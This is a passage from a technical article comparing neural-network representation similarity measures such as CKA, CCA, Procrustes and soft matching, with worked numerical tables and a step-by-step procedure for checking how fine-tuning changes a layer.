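| One feature strengthened, weights adjusted | no | large false alarm | smaller false alarm | no response |
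| Features duplicated, weights adjusted | no | large false alarm | smaller false alarm | no response |
| Whole representation rotated | only if later weights or probes stay fixed | no response | no response | no response |

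## Which measures see what CKA misses, and at what cost?

Similarity measures differ in how heavily they weight high-variance directions and in which transformations leave their scores unchanged. CKA understates changes in low-variance directions because it gives those directions little weight, and it misses rotations because it is invariant to them. A measure can therefore fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

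### Weighting and invariance

In the first example with four photographs, the second network kept the animal–vehicle feature, whose singular value is 4, and lost the lighting feature, whose singular value is 2. Each measure's score for this replacement is 4^k / (4^k + 2^k), where only the power k depends on the measure. The last column of the table lists the changes to a representation that don't lower its score against the original.

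| Measure | Power k | Score after the replacement | Changes that leave a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 4 | 0.94 | rotation, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes cosine | 2 | 0.80 | rotation, uniform scaling |
| One-to-one neuron matching | 2 | 0.80 | reordering, uniform scaling |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.67 | any invertible linear map |
| CCA | 0 | 0.50 | any invertible linear map |

Like CCA, PWCCA gives a score of 1 when a representation is compared with a rotated copy of itself. Rotation can change the weights PWCCA uses to average the canonical correlations, but every correlation is 1, so the weighted average is also 1.

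The two choices are linked. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps can't depend on variance when comparing two representations. Conversely, a measure that gives every component equal variance and then ignores rotations in effect ignores all invertible linear maps.

### Between CCA and CKA

Canonical ridge, the regularised form of CCA, replaces each eigenvalue λ in the CKA formula with λ/(λ + κ). It comes from adding a penalty on large weights, κ‖w‖², to the correlation that CCA maximises. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with a suitable normalisation, the result is ordinary CKA on rescaled data, so a user can divide each principal component by √(λ + κ) and run existing CKA code.

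The photographs show what an intermediate setting can achieve. The table gives computed values for three cases: the loss of the lighting feature, the same loss when each network also has a faint trace of the feature it otherwise lacks, and the harmless change in which the lighting neuron becomes four times as strong.

| κ | Lighting replaced | Replaced, with faint traces | Lighting strengthened |
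|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| very large (CKA) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

At κ = 4, the measure ranks the loss as more serious than the strengthening and handles the faint traces correctly. CCA fails on the traces, and CKA puts the loss and the strengthening in the wrong order. But κ = 4 works here because it equals the eigenvalue of the feature that matters, which a researcher wouldn't normally know. At κ = 16 the order is already wrong. It therefore makes sense to report the score at several values of κ, from the noise variance (if there is an estimate) up to the largest eigenvalue.

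*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes a different range of measures, from CCA to Procrustes. Each measure first transforms both representations, for example by centring them, then finds the smallest distance or angle between them over a chosen set of alignments. The alignments must preserve distances and form a group, so that aligning X to Y is equivalent to aligning Y to X. If the alignments are linear, the set must be the orthogonal transformations or a subgroup of them, such as reorderings of the neurons.

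Partial whitening moves the Procrustes measure towards CCA by making the variances of the components more equal before the alignment. It replaces each singular value s with αs + (1 − α), where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 changes nothing and gives Procrustes, while setting it to 0 makes every singular value 1 and gives CCA.

The effect of an intermediate α depends on the units of the activations, because s has units and the 1 − α added to it has none. With α = 0.5, replacing the lighting gives a cosine of 0.74 for the photographs as given, but 0.63 if the representations are first scaled to unit norm (both computed). Papers that report α should therefore also report the scaling.

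Williams and colleagues were mainly concerned with the triangle inequality, which means that two networks close to a third can't be far from each other. Clustering methods rely on it. The usual dissimilarity, 1 minus the similarity, violated it for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for about 10% of sampled pairs of image networks. The angle whose cosine is the similarity always satisfies it. Using the angle helps when comparing hundreds of checkpoints, but it doesn't change the weighting or the invariance to rotation.

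### Whitening and removing the head

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA on fully whitened representations equals the mean squared canonical correlation, up to a factor that depends on the two widths. Whitened CKA therefore has all of CCA's problems, including a high chance level. For two unrelated 768-neuron layers compared on 1,000 inputs, the expected score after whitening is 768/999, or 0.77. Without whitening, it would be 0.03 if the eigenvalues fall off as 1/i (both computed).

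Discarding the smallest components before whitening lowers the chance level. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) reduced each layer to 100 dimensions and set α to 0, because the additional invariance made different types of layer easier to compare. Such a measure weights the 100 retained components equally and ignores the rest, so it is sensitive to changes in the middle of the spectrum but not in the far tail. In the earlier example with 768 components, replacing components 11 to 100 would lower the mean canonical correlation to 0.10, but replacing components 101 to 768 would not lower it (computed).

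The opposite approach is to remove the largest components and compute CKA on the rest. In the 768-component example, replacing everything after the 20th component leaves ordinary CKA at 0.97 or above. With the ten largest components removed from both representations, CKA can fall to 0.49. It doesn't fall further because components 11 to 20, which are unchanged, now dominate the score, so one removal isn't enough. Repeating the calculation with 10, 20, 50 and 100 components removed shows how far down the spectrum the two representations agree.

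CKA after removing the head depends on how the head is removed. In the example where the lighting became four times as strong, lighting is the second component before the change and the first after it. Removing each network's own largest component leaves the lighting in the original and the animal–vehicle feature in the changed network, so CKA is 0, although the change erased neither feature. If the animal–vehicle pattern is removed from both instead, the lighting remains in both and CKA is 1. It is therefore safer to regress the leading patterns u₁ to u_k of the original representation out of both matrices.

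Removing the top components also flattens the spectrum. In the 768-component example, removing the top ten raises the participation ratio from 32 to 196 and CKA's chance level with 1,000 inputs from 0.03 to 0.16 (computed), so debiased CKA is essential here.

### What equal weighting costs

The clearest example of the drawback is the BERT comparison described earlier, in which the PWCCA distance was larger for a change of seed than for any change of layer. Ding and colleagues also ran that comparison with Procrustes, which did better than PWCCA but worse than CKA. It could distinguish layers once they were four or five layers apart.

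They attribute PWCCA's failure to the small components, which vary with the seed but tend to persist from one layer of a network to the next. The effect could be large. If two seeds of the 768-component layer shared only the 50 largest components, their mean canonical correlation would be 0.07, while their CKA would be at least 0.99. If another layer of the same network kept all 768 components and changed only their strengths, its mean canonical correlation with the first layer would be 1.

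Some differences between seeds affect behaviour, as the HANS results showed, so not all of the difference PWCCA measures between seeds is error. But anyone who uses it to compare separately trained models needs to know how far apart two ordinary training runs are on the same measure. The problem is smaller for a model and its fine-tuned version because they share the same starting weights. Their small components don't come from separate random initialisations, so a change in those components is more likely to come from the fine-tuning.

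Flexible measures also need more data. In convolutional networks, Williams and colleagues found that distances that allow any linear alignment needed more inputs to converge than distances that allow only rotations or reorderings. A flexible alignment can fit accidental features of a small sample.

### Matching neurons instead of rotating

None of these reweightings detects a rotation. To detect one, a measure has to restrict how the two representations can be aligned. One-to-one matching allows only reorderings of the neurons. It pairs each neuron in one network with one in the other, choosing the pairing that minimises the total squared difference. Standard algorithms find this pairing without trying every possible order.

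One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removes this restriction by letting a neuron split its match among several partners. Each neuron in a layer of N neurons distributes a total weight of 1/N, and each neuron in the other layer, of M neurons, receives a total of 1/M. The method chooses the weights that minimise the weighted sum of squared distances between matched neurons' activations across the inputs. When the layers have equal width, this gives the same pairing as one-to-one matching.

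A related score uses correlations instead of distances. When both representations have the same number of neurons, it is the average correlation between matched neurons. The score is 0 after the 90° rotation that made the old readout useless and 0.67 after a 45° rotation (both computed), whereas CKA is 1 in both cases.

The equal shares prevent an error that affects simpler methods. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron in X resembles any in Y. A third network, Z, contains copies of all six. If each neuron in X or Y is matched to the most similar neuron in Z, both networks match Z perfectly, even though they have nothing in common. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 against Z, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in that network.

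Khosla and Williams demonstrated the difference on the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image network. Many of these filters detect edges. A random rotation leaves hardly any recognisable edge detectors, but CKA, CCA and Procrustes still treat the original and rotated filters as equivalent, while soft matching distinguishes them.

The drawback of matching scores depends on how arbitrary a network's neurons are. If two training runs arrived at the same representation in randomly rotated coordinates, a low matching score between them would be meaningless. Khosla and Williams tested this by rotating one of two separately trained networks away from its native coordinates in small steps. The matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, for networks that differed in seed, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training data (CIFAR-10 and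 CIFAR-100). Separately trained image networks therefore share some of their axes. The 2024 work on privileged axes discussed earlier extended this finding to comparisons with brains.

The shared axes are similar but far from identical, so a matching score between two training runs still reflects both harmless differences in coordinates and real differences. Soft matching also gives a misleadingly low score when features are duplicated, as described in the previous section. For the two networks that each have ten copies of a different neuron, the correlation score is 0.18 and CKA is 0.20 (computed).

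Soft matching doesn't help detect changes in low-variance directions either. The distance version gives more weight to neurons with larger activations. The correlation version puts all neurons on the same scale, but if each neuron mixes many components, the highest-variance components still dominate every neuron's activations.

### Comparing in the original coordinates

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, their neurons don't need to be matched. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so each neuron corresponds to the one at the same index in the other model. The direct cosine, tr(XᵀY) / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F), can therefore compare the two representations neuron by neuron.

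This also suits stored probes better than soft matching does. A probe assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. If two neurons swap roles, the probe fails, but soft matching still gives a perfect score.

The best cosine after reordering is at least as large as the direct cosine, and the Procrustes cosine is at least as large as both, because each measure allows every alignment that the previous one does and more. The gaps between them therefore show which kind of alignment accounts for a change. The values below are for the first network in the photograph example.

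| Change | Direct cosine | After the best reordering | Procrustes cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 90° | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Lighting replaced by format | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Lighting four times as strong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

In the last two rows, alignment doesn't help at all, so neither change involves a rotation. The cosines can't distinguish between the two changes. To do that, a researcher needs to look at the components or train a probe.

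The best rotation is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. With few inputs and many neurons, Q will fit noise, so it should be fitted on one set of inputs and evaluated on another.

### Do neighbour-based kernels help?

Some recent proposals change the kernel instead of the weighting or the alignment. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) introduced manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA). For each input, MKA keeps only the k nearest neighbours, gives closer ones more weight, and adjusts the scale so that the weights add up to the same total for every input. A distant outlier therefore has no more influence than any other input.

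The tests of MKA target a different weakness of CKA, its dependence on large distances. In one, two clusters of points moved further apart while the arrangement within each stayed the same. CKA fell as the distance grew, but MKA stayed high and steady. In another, five concentric rings merged one at a time. MKA ordered the stages correctly for every number of neighbours tried, whereas ordinary CKA failed to track the change.

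On the ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank for images, but CKA was clearly better for language. On graphs, MKA did about as well as other neighbour-based measures. A simpler variant, which applies an RBF kernel only to the nearest neighbours, matched or beat MKA in many cases, so most of the benefit may come from restricting CKA to neighbours.

Islam and colleagues did not test the effects of deleting small components or rotating the representation. With ordinary Euclidean distances, MKA can't detect a rotation, because every input keeps the same neighbours at the same distances. It can detect a change in the tail only if the change affects which inputs are close together. That happened with a narrow RBF kernel in the example with eight photographs but not in the one with four. MKA showed less similarity than CKA between the later layers of ten ResNet-18 networks trained from different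 seeds. This might reflect differences in weak features, but nobody has checked whether those differences affect what the networks can do.

### A procedure for a fine-tuned model

No single score detects both changes in low-variance directions and rotations, but a few measurements that take little compute can do so together. The procedure below compares one layer before and after fine-tuning. It uses the same inputs and token positions for both models, with several times as many inputs as neurons. Some inputs should come from the fine-tuning domain and some from outside it.

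1. Plot both spectra and calculate the participation ratio. The formula √(Σ_{i≤k}λᵢ² / Σᵢλᵢ²) gives the CKA that would remain if everything after component k disappeared, which shows how much of this particular layer CKA can monitor. Record the shift in the mean activation as well, since centring removes it.
2. Calculate debiased CKA, and compare the drop with a baseline. Suitable baselines are several runs of the same fine-tuning with different seeds, and a run of similar length on unrelated, harmless data.
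3. Calculate the direct cosine and the Procrustes cosine on inputs that were not used to fit the rotation.
4. For each original component, predict its pattern uᵢ from the new layer by linear regression, and record the share of variance explained on held-out inputs. Then do the reverse, predicting each new component from the old layer. A small ridge penalty stops faint traces from counting as full matches.
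5. For each task that matters, test the old readout with its old threshold, then a readout retrained on the new activations.

The fourth step avoids the choice of weighting. In Kornblith and colleagues' formulas, the unweighted average of these explained shares over the original components is the mean squared canonical correlation, and the variance-weighted average is the linear regression score. A plot of all the shares shows differences between components that either average would hide.

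To compare the measures' results, suppose fine-tuning makes only one of four changes to the layer with 768 components and eigenvalues falling as 1/i. The values are computed, assuming enough inputs to make sampling error negligible.

| What fine-tuning did | CKA | Procrustes cosine | Direct cosine | Old components predictable from the new layer | New components not predictable from the old layer |
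|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated the layer by 60° in 384 separate planes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 768 | 0 |
| Replaced everything after the 50th component | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50 | 718 |
| Added half as much variance again in 500 new directions | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 768 | 500 |
| Made the fifth component five times as strong | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 768 | 0 |

CKA is high for the first three changes, even though the second loses 718 of the 768 components. It is low for the fourth, although that change loses nothing that a retrained linear readout could use. A high CKA with a clearly lower Procrustes cosine suggests a change in the weaker components, and the last two columns show whether the layer lost old structure or gained new structure. A high Procrustes cosine with a low direct cosine indicates a rotation.

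Real fine-tuning will combine these changes, and most components will be partly predictable. We also need the seed baseline here. If the components after the 200th differ between repeated runs of the same fine-tuning, a change there in one run is probably not a specific effect of the training data.

The readouts show whether a change matters for a given task. If the old readout still works at its old threshold, the change hasn't affected that use of the layer, whatever the similarity scores are. If it fails but a retrained one succeeds, the information is still there but the old readout no longer decodes it. Trying repairs from least to most flexible narrows down the cause. If resetting the threshold is enough, the readout's scores have shifted or changed scale. If the old readout works after undoing the best-fitting rotation, the representation has rotated. If the repair requires a general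 linear map, some directions have also been stretched or mixed.

If the retrained readout also does worse than the original, the information is less available to a linear readout, and the fourth step shows which components are missing. A non-linear probe may still recover the information. If the retrained readout does better than the original, fine-tuning has made a distinction easier to read. A developer should look for this when checking whether a model has acquired an unwanted ability.

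The label-based version of kernel alignment can't replace the probe in this step, because it weights each component by its variance. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, write the alignment between a representation and a target in terms of the spectrum. For a target entirely along component i, their formula reduces to λᵢ/√Σⱼλⱼ². The alignment is 0.008 (computed) for the 100th component in the example, even though a linear probe could read the target perfectly.

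For abilities that no simple probe captures, such as writing fluent text, the later layers of the original model can serve as the old readout. In this method, called stitching, the researcher fits a map from the new model's activations to the original's and runs the rest of the original model on the result. Insulla and colleagues relate the additional error of a stitched model to kernel alignment, and state that alignment can bound this error if there is a limit to how much the later layers amplify small differences. The bound gives only a maximum error, so the stitched model still has to be tested on the task. If it performs well with a fitted map but badly when the activations go in unchanged, the new layer still carries the information required for the task, but in a form that the original weights can't use directly.
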